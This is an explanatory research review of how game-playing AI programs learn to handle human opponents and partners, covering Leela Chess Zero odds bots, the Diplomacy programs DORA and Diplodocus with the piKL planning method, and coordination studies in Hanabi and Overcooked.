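With perfect play on both sides, every chess position is a win, a draw or a loss. An engine that starts without a knight, a rook or a queen is almost certainly in a lost position, where every legal move loses to perfect play. Equilibrium play guarantees only the value of the position, here a loss, so it gives the engine no basis for choosing among its moves.

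People still have reasons to choose between moves that all lose to perfect play. In *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*, the grandmaster Larry Kaufman (2024) discussed a position with two such moves, one that gave up a rook and one that allowed a checkmate beginning with a sacrifice. He preferred the second because anybody would take the rook, while even a grandmaster might overlook the checkmate. He argued that a 1% chance of saving the game is better than a 0.001% chance.

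Kaufman helps run versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learned chess through self-play, on the free website Lichess. These versions give "odds", meaning that they start without one or more pieces. The first ones used Leela's ordinary networks with a setting called contempt, which makes the engine allow for a weaker opponent. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reported that this worked badly with large handicaps. The networks had learned from normal games, and when a bishop was missing, they evaluated some positions as though the bishop were still on the board.

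The developers then trained new networks for odds play. Marcogio9 (2024) explained in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* that Leela played the training games a knight down against an engine that emulated strong human play. Kaufman, in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, put the number at 100,000 to 500,000 games per network. The opponents were networks trained on human games, such as Maia, a family of programs that predict the moves of players at a given level. Kolby Mcgowan, another developer, added in the same discussion that the odds network learns handicap play for one colour and human play for the other, so the search can look for moves that people are likely to miss.

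The search also needed changing. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) tested queen odds against a fixed opponent and found that ordinary search won 23% of games when it examined 100 positions per move and 35% at 800, but only 25% at 20,000. With more analysis, the search finds the right reply to every trap and plays as if the opponent will find it too.

Joshi's method keeps the simulated opponent fallible. Suppose a trap leaves the opponent two plausible replies, a natural capture that loses and a quiet move that wins, and a brief search splits its visits 60 to 40 between them. With more visits, ordinary search would find that the capture is bad and choose the quiet move nearly every time, which makes the trap look useless. Joshi's search fixes the opponent's proportions after a set number of visits and continues to sample the replies at 60 to 40, so the trap keeps its value. It still analyses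 the engine's own moves in depth. With this method, Leela won 37%, 58% and 82% of games at the same three settings. Against people online, the bots gained about 150 points on the Elo scale, the standard measure of chess strength. A player with that advantage would be expected to score about 70%.

These are some of the results against strong human players:

| Handicap | Opponent | Time per player | Leela's wins | Draws | Leela's losses |
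|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | 14 | 2 | 2 |
| Knight | Grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 13 | 2 | 1 |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 39 | 11 | 9 |
| Rook | 17 players in Jerusalem, from club players to international masters | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 18 | 8 | 5 |

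Marcogio9 reported the Lenderman match. Nakamura, one of the world's strongest players, did better than his peers at knight odds. According to Chessdom's *Hikaru Nakamura vs Leela*, other players in the world top 50 had scored 4% in 80 games against the same version of Leela, with no wins. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, recorded the rook-odds match and noted that Nakamura had drawn an even faster match in which Leela started a queen down.

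The last two rows come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). Among people who started with an extra rook, no winner scored below 97% on Lichess's accuracy measure, which compares a player's moves with those of a strong engine. Some players lost with 90% to 92%.

In March 2026, Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) described an offer of $300 to the first titled player who beat Leela over 30 consecutive blitz games. Leela gave up its queen in return for one of the opponent's knights. Early on, it scored over 86% in about 300 games, and the organisers allowed more time per game. Several grandmasters and nine international masters tried at the slower speed, but only Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a blitz rating above 2700, came out ahead, 20 points to 14.

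People make fewer errors when they have more time, which reduces Leela's advantage. At rook odds, Leela performed about 600 rating points lower in the slow Jerusalem games than in blitz. Kaufman, who reported on the event, estimated that a fair opponent in slow chess would be an international master rated about 2400 at rook odds and a strong grandmaster rated about 2600 at knight odds. He reported in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025) that Benjamin, a grandmaster, led a slow match at knight odds by 4 to 3 with one game left.

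Some of Leela's success would carry over to any opponent. Kaufman argues that a player who is behind should avoid even exchanges against anyone, because 8 points of material against 9 is better than 4 against 5. He is confident that the odds versions do far better than ordinary engines against programs trained on human games, and thinks the advantage is probably smaller against conventional engines. So the results don't show how much of Leela's success comes from predicting human error, although Joshi's comparison shows that allowing for a fallible opponent matters a great deal.

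The developers tune the bots for each handicap and the level of player it suits, but not for individual opponents. A bot can therefore give up winning chances against someone who doesn't match that level. According to the Jerusalem report, Leela plays as if the opponent were strong enough to score 50% at the given odds, so it often allows a draw by repetition if the opening goes well for the human. Weaker players accept the draw, while stronger ones play on. Leela's performance rating in Jerusalem was 2321 overall but 2417 against titled players. In the 2024 discussion of the Liang match, an amateur reported scoring 45% against the queen-for-knight bot, with nine draws and one loss in ten blitz games. The masters in the first 300 games of the 2026 challenge, who needed wins to claim the prize, scored under 14% against a later version.

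## Why did self-play without human data do poorly with people?

Leela's odds networks trained against imitations of human players because perfect play gave them no way to choose between losing moves. In Diplomacy, a program has a different reason to learn about people, because a player can hardly win without help from opponents. That help works only if both sides have the same plan in mind.

### Matching orders in Diplomacy

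In Diplomacy, seven players compete for a map of Europe with 75 locations, 34 of them supply centres. Each player starts with three or four units, and the first to control 18 centres wins. Every turn, the players secretly write an order for each of their units, then reveal all the orders at once. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring location, carry an army across water or support another unit, including another player's. One unit can't drive out another on its own, but an attacker with one supporter beats a defender with none.

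A support order has no effect unless it matches what the other unit does. Suppose Germany has an army in Munich, Austria has one in Vienna, and both want to drive an Italian army out of Tyrolia, which borders both cities. Either army can do this by attacking with the other's support. If both attack, or both give support, the Italian army stays. In no-press Diplomacy the players can't exchange messages, so Germany and Austria have to infer each other's intentions from earlier moves.

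If nobody reaches 18 centres, researchers usually score each player by squaring their centre count and dividing it by the sum of all players' squared counts. Four survivors with 15, 10, 6 and 3 centres would score 61%, 27%, 10% and 2%. The scores add up to 100%, so seven equally good players would average 14.3% each.

### How self-play settles on a plan

The choice between the two attacks on Tyrolia can be simplified to a game in which two allies each choose plan A or plan B. They score 1 if they choose the same plan and 0 otherwise, so both choosing A and both choosing B are equilibria. Game theorists call the problem of settling on the same equilibrium "equilibrium selection."

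Self-play solves this problem only for the program and its copies. If the copies choose A with probability p, then A earns p on average and B earns 1 − p, so training pushes them towards whichever plan they already choose more often. Chance decides which plan that is, for example through the initial settings of a neural network. Either way, the program ends up scoring 1 with its copies.

Suppose people choose A nine times in ten. A program that settled on A scores 0.9 with them, while one that settled on B scores 0.1. More self-play won't help the second program, because it already coordinates perfectly with itself and has no mistakes left to correct. Knowing only that most people choose A, which is a very crude population model, would be enough to fix this. The program that settled on A does better with people than they do with each other, because two people match only 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%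 of the time.

Real games have many more than two workable plans. The Lemonade Stand Game, in which players space themselves around a ring, has infinitely many. A turn in Diplomacy may involve several choices like the one over Tyrolia, and a program could agree with people on some and clash with them on others.

This problem does not arise in two-player zero-sum games, where an opponent who departs from equilibrium can only help the equilibrium player. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) show the contrast with two tiny games in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. In the competitive game, the program picks the option that guarantees it at least 3 points, and it gets 7 when the person makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the program aims for an outcome worth 8 points to both players, but the person makes a mistake and both get 1, the worst result in the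 game.

### DORA, a Diplomacy program without human data

The first program to learn no-press Diplomacy without human games was DORA, from Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders in a turn, far too many to examine. DORA therefore uses one neural network to propose plausible combinations and another to estimate how well each player stands. In every turn of its training games, it goes through these steps:

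1. The proposal network suggests up to 50 combinations of orders for each player.
2. The program computes an approximate equilibrium among these suggestions by regret matching, which uses running totals much as Pluribus did.
3. It looks for good moves that the network missed by changing the orders of neighbouring units. If a changed combination does better against the equilibrium, the program adds it and recomputes.
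4. It adjusts both networks towards the result.

The researchers first tested the method on France against Austria, a popular two-player, zero-sum version of Diplomacy. Five people ranked between 1st and 29th at this version on webdiplomacy.net could practise against DORA as often as they liked before 26 official games. DORA's average score was 87%, or 78% after adjusting for luck in its own random choices, and none of the five had a winning record against it.

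DORA was still far from a perfect equilibrium strategy. A program trained specifically to beat DORA won about 90% of its games against it. The human experts did not find the weaknesses that this program exploited.

In 2021 the researchers had no human opponents for the seven-player game, so they used programs that had learned from human games. One was SearchBot, which imitates recorded human play and improves on it by looking one turn ahead. Another started from networks trained on human games and continued training through self-play, considering only moves proposed by a fixed model that imitated human play. The table shows how one copy of a program did against six copies of another.

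| Single program | Six opponents | Average score of the single program |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | Second training run of DORA | 7.5% |
| Second training run of DORA | DORA | 3.2% |
| Program started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| SearchBot | Program started from human games | 0.5% |
| Program started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |
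| DORA | Program started from human games | 2.2% |

The two runs of DORA used the same method and differed only in their random starting point, yet each scored far below an equal share of 14.3% when it played among copies of the other. If one run had simply been weaker, the other should have scored above 14.3% against it. The better explanation is that they had learned incompatible ways of playing.

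Incompatibility also helps to explain DORA's results against SearchBot. A single SearchBot scored almost nothing against six DORAs, while a single DORA scored only a few percentage points below an equal share against six SearchBots. DORA's shortfall may also be partly due to weak play. An earlier version trained without a search for missed moves scored 3.5% among SearchBots, and brief further training with that search raised its score to 8.0%.

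Results for the program that started from human games suggest that prolonged self-play reduces compatibility with people. Its score among SearchBots fell from 36.3% after 50,000 training updates to 34.3% after 100,000 and 28.4% after 300,000. But SearchBot only imitates people, so these scores could not establish how DORA would do with real people.

### DORA among people

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one program. The people knew a program was playing but not which player it was, so they couldn't gang up on it.

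DORA played 50 games and scored 13%, with a standard error of 3 points. It ranked 32nd of the 43 participants with at least five games, on an Elo scale that adjusted for the strength of opponents and each player's starting country. Three other programs and 28 people ranked above it, and 11 people ranked below.

DORA's score of 13% is statistically indistinguishable from an equal share, so it played about as well as the average participant. The same general method had beaten leading specialists in the two-player version, but here it gave no advantage. In the same tournament, a program called Diplodocus, which combined self-play with a model of human play, scored 27%.

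Three expert players reviewed games by each program without knowing which was which, and all of them rated DORA poorly. One said it made sensible offers of support but misjudged what people were likely to do. In a game as Turkey, it repeatedly moved as if Russia would not attack. The same expert thought DORA did not "account for vindictiveness over always playing best". Another said it attacked too many neighbours at once and did badly after annoying them. Because DORA trained against copies of itself, it would never have met a player who weakened their own position to pursue a grudge.

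### Hanabi and the problem of private codes

Some researchers have tried to prevent programs from learning arbitrary conventions. Their main test has been Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. The team builds five stacks, one per colour, from 1 up to 5, and loses one of three lives whenever someone plays a card that doesn't fit. Players share a limited supply of hints, each of which points out all of a partner's cards of one colour or one number.

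Programs that learn Hanabi by self-play invent private codes. Carroll and colleagues mention one in which a hint of "red" or "yellow" meant that the partner could play their newest card. No human partner would guess this, because the colour had nothing to do with the message.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) proposed a remedy that uses the symmetries of a game, and illustrated it with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever and score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine because they are worth more, but two programs from separate runs will pick the same one only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. The 0.9 lever is the only one that stands out, so two strangers who both reason this way will pull it and score 0.9.

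Other-play finds this solution by randomly renaming interchangeable options in every training game, separately for each copy of the program. In Hanabi the colours are interchangeable, so one copy's "red" may be the other's "green", and a code that gives red a special meaning stops working. Hu and colleagues reported that programs trained this way did better than self-play programs when paired with independently trained partners, and got higher average scores with people in a preliminary test.

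Other-play discards useful conventions along with useless ones. In the game with plans A and B, it can't tell the plans apart, so it chooses at random and scores 0.5 with people. This avoids the risk of scoring 0.1 but gives up the chance of scoring 0.9. People can use the names of options or their order. Many might choose the first of ten identical levers in a row, for example, but other-play deliberately ignores such cues.

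*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) trains a player to interpret its partner's past actions as if a random player had chosen them. A hint then conveys only its literal content, such as "these two cards are red", because a random player has no intentions to infer. The method can be repeated, with each newly trained player interpreting past actions as if the previously trained player had chosen them, so more elaborate conventions can develop step by step from literal interpretations.

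*The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) gives a way to detect whether a partner's choices convey more than the literal content of the hints. For each card someone plays, the paper calculates the chance that it would fail given only that literal content and the visible cards. The convention gap is the average of these chances minus the share of plays that actually failed. For example, if the hints leave eight equally likely possibilities for a card and three of them are playable, the literal chance of failure is 62.5%. If such cards fail only 20% of the time, the gap is 42.5 percentage points, and the partner's choice of hint must have conveyed more than its literal meaning.

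| Games | Convention gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Pairs of people on the site hanab.live | +26.2 |
| People with a program as partner | +16.4 |
| Pairs of programs with hand-written rules | −0.6 |
| Off-belief learning, first level | +1.6 |
| Off-belief learning, fifth level | +21.7 |

Players on hanab.live belong to a community that publishes a system of conventions, so casual players would probably have a smaller gap. Off-belief learning came close to the hanab.live figure without training on any human games. But a gap shows only that the partner's choices conveyed something beyond their literal content. It doesn't show how much they conveyed or what, so two groups with equally large gaps may use the same hint in different ways.

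The games between 228 participants and three programs, none of which learned from human games, are more informative on this point. Two of the programs, Full and Intentional, choose hints by reasoning about what the person will do in response, and the third, Outer, does not. Going by the literal information in the hints, people took similar risks with all three, playing cards with a 38–41% chance of failure. With Outer, 34.4% of those cards failed, compared with 14.4% for the better of the other two. Two participants made over half the plays, but the difference also appeared when Fukushima and colleagues compared the same people's games with different programs.

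People therefore cooperated well with programs that gave hints for a reason they could recognise. The designers supplied that insight about human communication by hand, so the programs relied on human knowledge even though they had no human game records. Researchers have also built Hanabi programs using human records. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) trained its model of human play on about 240,000 two-player games. Scores don't capture everything people want from a partner. Fukushima and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people preferred a rule-based program to one trained by reinforcement learning, although the two scored about the same.

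### Practising with many partners in Overcooked

The other common test is a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen. They put ingredients in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and deliver it on a plate. Both earn the same reward for each delivery, and both can see the whole kitchen.

In the experiment by Carroll and colleagues, 60 people each played five kitchens with one of three kinds of program. Two kinds had learned only with other programs. The third had practised with a program trained to copy recorded human moves, a method called behavioural cloning. It did better than both others in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the other two.

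In one ring-shaped kitchen, both cooks could walk clockwise or anticlockwise. The self-play programs trained without human data usually relied on both moving in one direction for a given part of the task, and they kept colliding with people until the person gave way. In another kitchen, a self-play program used only one of two pots and stood waiting for soup from it while the person filled the other. The advantage of human data was smaller with real people than in simulations. Carroll and colleagues attributed this to people learning to work around an inflexible partner.

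They also suggested an alternative explanation for their result, that practice with a clumsy imitation of a person may help simply by exposing the program to more varied situations. If so, any varied partner would work. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) tested this idea with a method called fictitious co-play. The researchers trained 32 programs separately by self-play and saved each at three stages, as a beginner, when half-trained and when fully trained. A new program then learned to cooperate with all 96 of these partners, which did not adapt to it. The partners had different conventions because they came from separate training runs, and different levels of skill because they were saved at different stages.

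In games with 114 people, this program made significantly more deliveries than a self-play program and than one that had practised with an imitation of human play. People also preferred it as a partner. Training it with partners from earlier stages, both beginners and half-trained ones, was essential. With a simulated person, it made 10.6 deliveries per game, against 4.7 when it had trained without those partners. With a partner that moved at random, it made 8.6, against 1.0.

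This is good evidence that a program can cooperate with people without human data, but weaker evidence that human data is useless. The competing program's model of human play was built from half of only 25 recorded games across five kitchens. A better model might have changed the ranking, and Strouse and colleagues suggest combining varied partners with human data.

When play is repeated, a program that has practised with varied partners can do well without a model of people, because it can adapt to the person it meets. Suppose two allies choose between plans A and B ten times in a row and score a point each time they match. Each person always sticks to one plan, and nine people in ten prefer A. A self-play program that always plays B scores an average of 1 point in total over the ten rounds. A program that has practised with partners of both kinds can choose at random in the first round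 and then copy the person, which earns an average of 0.5 + 9 = 9.5 points. Knowing in advance that most people choose A raises this to 9.9. In a single round, the same knowledge raises the average from 0.5 to 0.9, so a model of people matters most when there is little chance to adapt.

A program can adapt only to kinds of behaviour it has practised with. In a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes, a person who dislikes onions may cook only tomato soup. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) found that a fictitious co-play program ignored this preference and added onions to the person's tomatoes, which made the soups worthless. The program's practice partners had all learned to pursue the game's official reward, so it had not practised with partners who had other preferences.

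### Stronger results in small kitchens

Later methods have mostly tried to generate more useful variety. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) presented CoMeDi, which searches for conventions that differ from one another. In a test with 25 people in the ring kitchen, it was the only program to score higher than an expert human partner, though the difference was only narrowly significant (p = 0.045). The people in this study did not share a single convention, so no program could have succeeded by learning only the most common one.

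Other researchers vary the kitchens instead of the partners. Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that training one program on many layouts might force it to learn more general ways of coordinating. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) took this approach with automatically generated layouts. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) chose both the training kitchens and the partners by how much the program could learn from them. The resulting program did better than earlier methods when paired with real people in kitchens it had not trained on.

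*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reported the strongest results. Its method penalises a practice partner for coming close to a chosen situation, such as a particular spot in the kitchen, so the partner has to find another way to do the job. Changing the penalised situation produces a different partner. The main program trains partly with these partners and partly with copies of itself, without being told which situations are penalised. The penalties gradually move away from essential steps, such as picking up a plate, because the main program learns little from a partner that can't do them.

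The table compares this method with ordinary self-play. "Separate run" means a partner that learned by the same method from a different random start. In the first task, four programs must each reach a different one of four destinations, which they can divide among themselves in 24 ways.

| Task | Self-play, with a copy of itself | Self-play, with a separate run | State blocking, with a copy of itself | State blocking, with a separate run |
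|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four destinations | 990 | 77 | 982 | 957 |
| Counter Circuit kitchen | 158 | 32 | 246 | 168 |
| Coordination Ring kitchen | 287 | 41 | 333 | 316 |
| Cramped Room kitchen | 253 | 187 | 257 | 256 |
| Forced Coordination kitchen | 200 | 10 | 193 | 160 |

Forty people then played one-minute games with programs from each method. State blocking scored highest in all five kitchens, ahead of fictitious co-play and the method that uses generated layouts. It also had the fewest collisions per delivery and the best ratings for smooth cooperation. No program in the comparison had practised with an imitation of people, as one did in Carroll's experiment, so the results don't show how state blocking compares with training on good human data.

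Overcooked may also be too easy a test of conventions. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) traced most coordination failures in the original game to situations that never came up in training. A program trained on a wide enough range of situations largely avoids these failures, whether or not it shares its partner's conventions. The new version adds tasks that wide experience alone cannot solve, including some in which the two players must work out a way to communicate during the game. The success of training with varied partners in the original kitchens is therefore mainly evidence of robustness to unfamiliar situations.

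### Where human data still seems to matter

Self-play has also produced a good partner for people in a game with more than two players. *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Jack Serrino and colleagues, 2019) describes DeepRole, a program that plays Avalon. In this game, five players belong to two secret teams, and some don't know who is on their side. They vote on who goes on each mission, and a player from the hostile team can secretly make a mission fail. DeepRole learned by self-play with a form of the counterfactual regret method that Pluribus used. In online games with people, it did better than human players as both a teammate and an opponent.

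DeepRole is a counterexample to any general claim that cooperation with people requires human data. Avalon probably suits self-play because its rules give most actions a clear meaning. A failed mission proves that someone on it was hostile, whatever conventions the players follow. The hard part is working out who is on which side, and a program can practise that by itself. By contrast, when two allies in Diplomacy choose which of them attacks Tyrolia, they can't deduce the answer, because both plans are equally good.

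Several features of Diplomacy make training with varied partners a poor substitute for knowledge of people. Players reveal their orders simultaneously, so a program sees its ally's choice only after its own move has succeeded or failed. A failed attack may lose it a unit or an ally, which makes learning by trial risky. The number of possible plans is also enormous. Strouse and colleagues warned that complex games might need an unrealistically large set of practice partners, and in 2022 Bakhtin and colleagues observed that methods without human data had not matched people in large-scale cooperative games. The best results since then come from a two-player cooking game set in small kitchens, so they don't contradict that observation.

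### Conventions learned from text

Language models learn by predicting large amounts of human writing, so a program built on one has already learned from human data, even if all its later training is self-play. Language is itself a convention. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that a program that learned to communicate entirely by self-play would almost certainly not end up speaking English, and an English speaker would find it a poor partner.

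A language model also learns expectations that people rarely state as rules. Hu and colleagues recall a well-known puzzle in which two people who have lost each other in New York must choose a meeting place without contact. Many people name Grand Central Terminal at noon, though nothing in the structure of the problem favours it. Other-play would have to treat every place as equivalent. A language model's training text includes material about Grand Central, and probably about the puzzle too, so the model in effect contains a population model that covers a vast range of situations with varying accuracy.

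A language model could know something about how people play a game without having trained on records of their games. For example, Hanabi players on hanab.live publish their conventions, so a language model may have read them, though it might still fail to use them at the right moment. The programs in these Overcooked and Hanabi experiments were not language models, so the results don't show how well reading can replace practice with people.

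Messages can also solve equilibrium selection directly. If Germany writes to Austria that Munich will attack and Vienna should support, and Austria agrees, neither has to guess the other's plan. Whether each will keep the agreement is still uncertain, and depends on trust and on what each would gain by breaking it. Keeping every record of human Diplomacy from a program that writes such messages would withhold information about how people move their armies, but not about what they tend to find fair, believable or worth retaliating against.

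## How does human-regularised planning work?

DORA learned only by playing against copies of itself, and it did no better than the average participant when it played with people. The simplest way to use records of human games is to train a program to make the same moves. But programs that only copy people are usually weaker than the people they copy, so researchers at Meta and their collaborators looked for a way to plan ahead while staying close to human play.

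### Copying people's moves

A program trained by behavioural cloning assigns a probability to each possible move in a position. Training raises the probability of the moves that people made. To clone Diplomacy players, Bakhtin and colleagues used about 46,000 games from webdiplomacy.net and trained only on moves by the top half of rated players.

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes how clones fall short in chess. The strongest version of Maia learned from players rated 1900 to 1999, yet it plays below that level except in the fastest games, where people have little time to think. The weakest versions seem to play better than the people they imitate, because copying the most common choice leaves out individual players' unusual mistakes. Both patterns fit the idea that a clone learns people's intuitions but not the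 calculation that strong players add to them.

Clones also fail in unfamiliar positions. One small error can lead to a position that rarely occurs in human games, where the clone has few examples to imitate and makes further errors. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, cloned Hanabi players from 46,525 three-player games. Clones playing with copies of themselves scored zero in 70.92% of games. After further self-play with a penalty for departing from the clone's choices, the programs scored zero in 0.27% of games and still predicted human moves nearly as well.

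### A penalty for departing from habit

The method that Jacob and colleagues developed, piKL, assumes that each player seeks reward while staying close to an anchor policy, which is the clone of human play. Each player tries to maximise

average reward − λ × D(π‖τ),

where π is the player's own strategy, τ is the anchor policy and λ (lambda) sets the weight on staying close to it. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

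D(π‖τ) = sum over all moves a of π(a) × log(π(a) / τ(a)).

The divergence is zero if the two strategies are identical, and it is largest when a player often makes a move that people rarely make. Suppose people choose one move 10% of the time and another 90%. The divergence is log(1/0.9), or about 0.11, for a player who always makes the common move, and log(1/0.1), or about 2.30, for a player who always makes the rare one.

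In Diplomacy, piKL works out a strategy for the current turn as follows:

1. One neural network proposes up to 30 likely combinations of orders for each player.
2. Every simulated player picks a combination at random according to its current probabilities.
3. For each combination that a player could have picked, a second network estimates the score it would have led to, given what the others just did. The program keeps a running average of these scores, Q(a).
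4. The program sets each player's new probabilities in proportion to exp[(Q(a) + λ log τ(a)) / (κ + λ)], where κ is a number that shrinks towards zero as the iterations add up. It then returns to step 2.

Once κ is negligible, the probability of a move is proportional to

τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ).

piKL weights each move by the probability that a human would choose it, multiplied by e^(reward/λ), so moves with higher rewards gain weight. Suppose one move has a reward of 0.30 and people choose it 10% of the time, while another has a reward of 0.25 and people choose it 90% of the time. With λ at 0.1, their weights are 0.1 × e³ ≈ 2.0 and 0.9 × e^2.5 ≈ 11.0, so piKL gives the better move a probability of 2.0 / 13.0, or about 15%.

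| Lambda | Predicted chance of the better move | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Very large (pure imitation) | 10% | 0.255 |
| 1 | 10.5% | 0.255 |
| 0.1 | 15.5% | 0.258 |
| 0.023 | about 50% | 0.275 |
| 0.01 | 94.3% | 0.297 |
| 0 (pure reward-seeking) | 100% | 0.300 |

The effect of a gain depends on its size relative to lambda. If the better move were worth 0.75 instead of 0.30, a player with a lambda of 0.1 would also choose it 94.3% of the time. The model therefore predicts that people follow habit when little is at stake and abandon it when a better move would gain them much more.

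### Still an equilibrium, but of a different game

piKL starts from human data, but all the simulated players adjust to one another, as they do in DORA's search, rather than sticking to the clone's predictions. piKL still computes an equilibrium, but of a game that penalises players for departing from human habit.

The two allies choosing between plan A and plan B show the difference this makes. People choose A nine times in ten, so they match 82% of the time. If both allies follow piKL with a lambda of 1, each leans further towards A because A is more likely to match, and each expects the other to do the same. The probabilities settle when both choose A about 96% of the time. The allies then match more often than people do, 92% of the time, and still mostly on the plan that people prefer.

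A low lambda weakens this pull. At 0.1, it is also an equilibrium for both allies to choose B nearly every time, because neither gains enough by switching alone. The problem is worse in ordinary self-play, where nothing favours the human plan.

The formal guarantees are strongest for two-player zero-sum games. Jacob and colleagues proved that the average strategy over all iterations converges to a Nash equilibrium of the penalised game. This strategy is also close to an equilibrium of the original game, where a player could gain at most λ × log(1/q) by deviating, with q being the anchor's probability for its least likely move. If λ is 0.01 and people choose the rarest move 10% of the time, the limit is about 0.023. For games with more players, they proved that each player does about as well in the long run, penalty included, as with the best fixed strategy in hindsight. They also proved that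 the strategy's divergence from the anchor can't end up larger than the range of possible rewards divided by λ.

If the anchor gives every move the same probability, piKL converges to a quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. In this equilibrium, the probability of a mistake falls exponentially with the expected payoff it loses, given that everyone else errs in the same way. The only human data this model of error needs is a value for lambda. But it can't represent a bad habit, because it never makes a worse move more likely than a better one. In the example with two moves, it would give the better one at least a 50% chance at any lambda, even though only 10% of people choose it.

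### Stronger and no less human

A moderate penalty often improves both strength and likeness to people. In 226 no-press Diplomacy games that the clone had not trained on, piKL with a lambda of 0.1 predicted people's orders about as accurately as the clone. Against six copies of the clone, it scored 1.4 times as much as the clone did. With a lambda of 0.001, it was slightly stronger than search without a penalty and predicted people better.

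In chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues used ordinary tree search that started from the clone's predictions, which has nearly the same effect as a KL penalty. On players rated around 1900, search raised Maia's accuracy in predicting moves from 53.2% to 54.3%, and the same setting scored 88% against Maia without search. The improvement was 0.2 percentage points for players rated around 1100 and 0.5 for those around 1500. Search probably helps more with stronger players because they plan more. When the search gave too little weight to the clone's predictions, it predicted moves less accurately than the clone alone.

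### A mixture of player types

Using a single lambda assumes that everybody is equally attached to habit. Suppose two moves are equally common among people, but one is worth 0.2 less than the other. With a lambda of 0.01, the chance that somebody makes the worse move is about two in a billion, which is implausibly low. With a lambda of 0.1, it is 12%. If half of the players have a lambda of 0.01 and half have a lambda of 0.1, the overall chance is 6%.

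Bakhtin and colleagues built this idea into DiL-piKL, short for "distributional lambda piKL". In each iteration, every simulated player draws a lambda at random from a fixed list and uses it to choose a move. Each lambda stands for a player type. High values represent habit-bound players, and low values represent strong planners. The program assumes that each player knows their own type, but the others know only how common each type is.

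The program itself then plays with a low lambda. In the game with plans A and B, a partner who always chooses A does better with people than one who imitates them, so it helps to predict people's habits without sharing them. After the first turn, the program drew the other players' lambdas from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 with equal probability and used 0.0001 for its own move. On the first turn it used higher values throughout, to make its openings more varied and more like people's.

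Varying the two settings separately gives familiar strategies. If every lambda is close to zero, the result is an ordinary equilibrium, and if every lambda is very large, the result is imitation of people. If the others' lambda is very large and the program's is zero, the program plays a best response to players who imitate people. DiL-piKL also converges in two-player zero-sum games, where both its average strategy and the strategy from its latest iteration approach the only equilibrium of the penalised game with types.

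### Self-play with an anchor

Planning one turn ahead requires estimating how good each resulting position is, and a clone's estimates assume that everyone will keep playing like a clone. When Bakhtin and colleagues added DiL-piKL to networks trained only on human games, it did little better than search without a penalty. The large gains came from also using it in self-play.

The training method follows DORA's, with two main changes. The networks start from the human clone instead of from random settings, and DiL-piKL replaces the search for an ordinary equilibrium on every turn. The anchor and the list of lambdas stay fixed throughout, so the pull towards human play doesn't fade as training goes on. In training games, the program chooses its moves using lambdas drawn at random from the list, so the networks learn from positions created both by players who stick to human habits and by strong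 planners.

A program that starts from human games can still get worse at predicting people's moves during self-play. Bakhtin and colleagues retrained an earlier program that began with the clone and continued by self-play with no penalty, and its accuracy declined during training, as DORA's did. Diplodocus trained with the penalty, and its accuracy stayed high while its score against human-like programs rose.

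Diplodocus-High was trained on the assumption that players had a lambda of 0.01 or 0.1, and Diplodocus-Low on the assumption that they had a lambda of 0.0001 or 0.1. BRBot, built for comparison, learned a best response to cloned human play. In its training games, one player sought only reward and the other six imitated people.

### The tournament with people

Each of the three programs played 50 games in the same 200-game tournament as DORA. Turns were limited to five minutes, and games ended at a random point. The organisers paid people by the hour instead of by result, to reduce the temptation to collude. The table also gives each program's average score in 1,000 games against a fixed set of other programs.

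| Program | Rank among people | Average score with people | Average score with programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4 | 28% ± 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4 | 29% ± 1 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% ± 4 | 18% ± 1 |

An equal share is 14.3%, and the figures after ± are standard errors in percentage points. The ranking covers the 43 participants with at least five games. The best-ranked person came second, with 25% over 13 games, and the person who played the most games scored 22% over 57.

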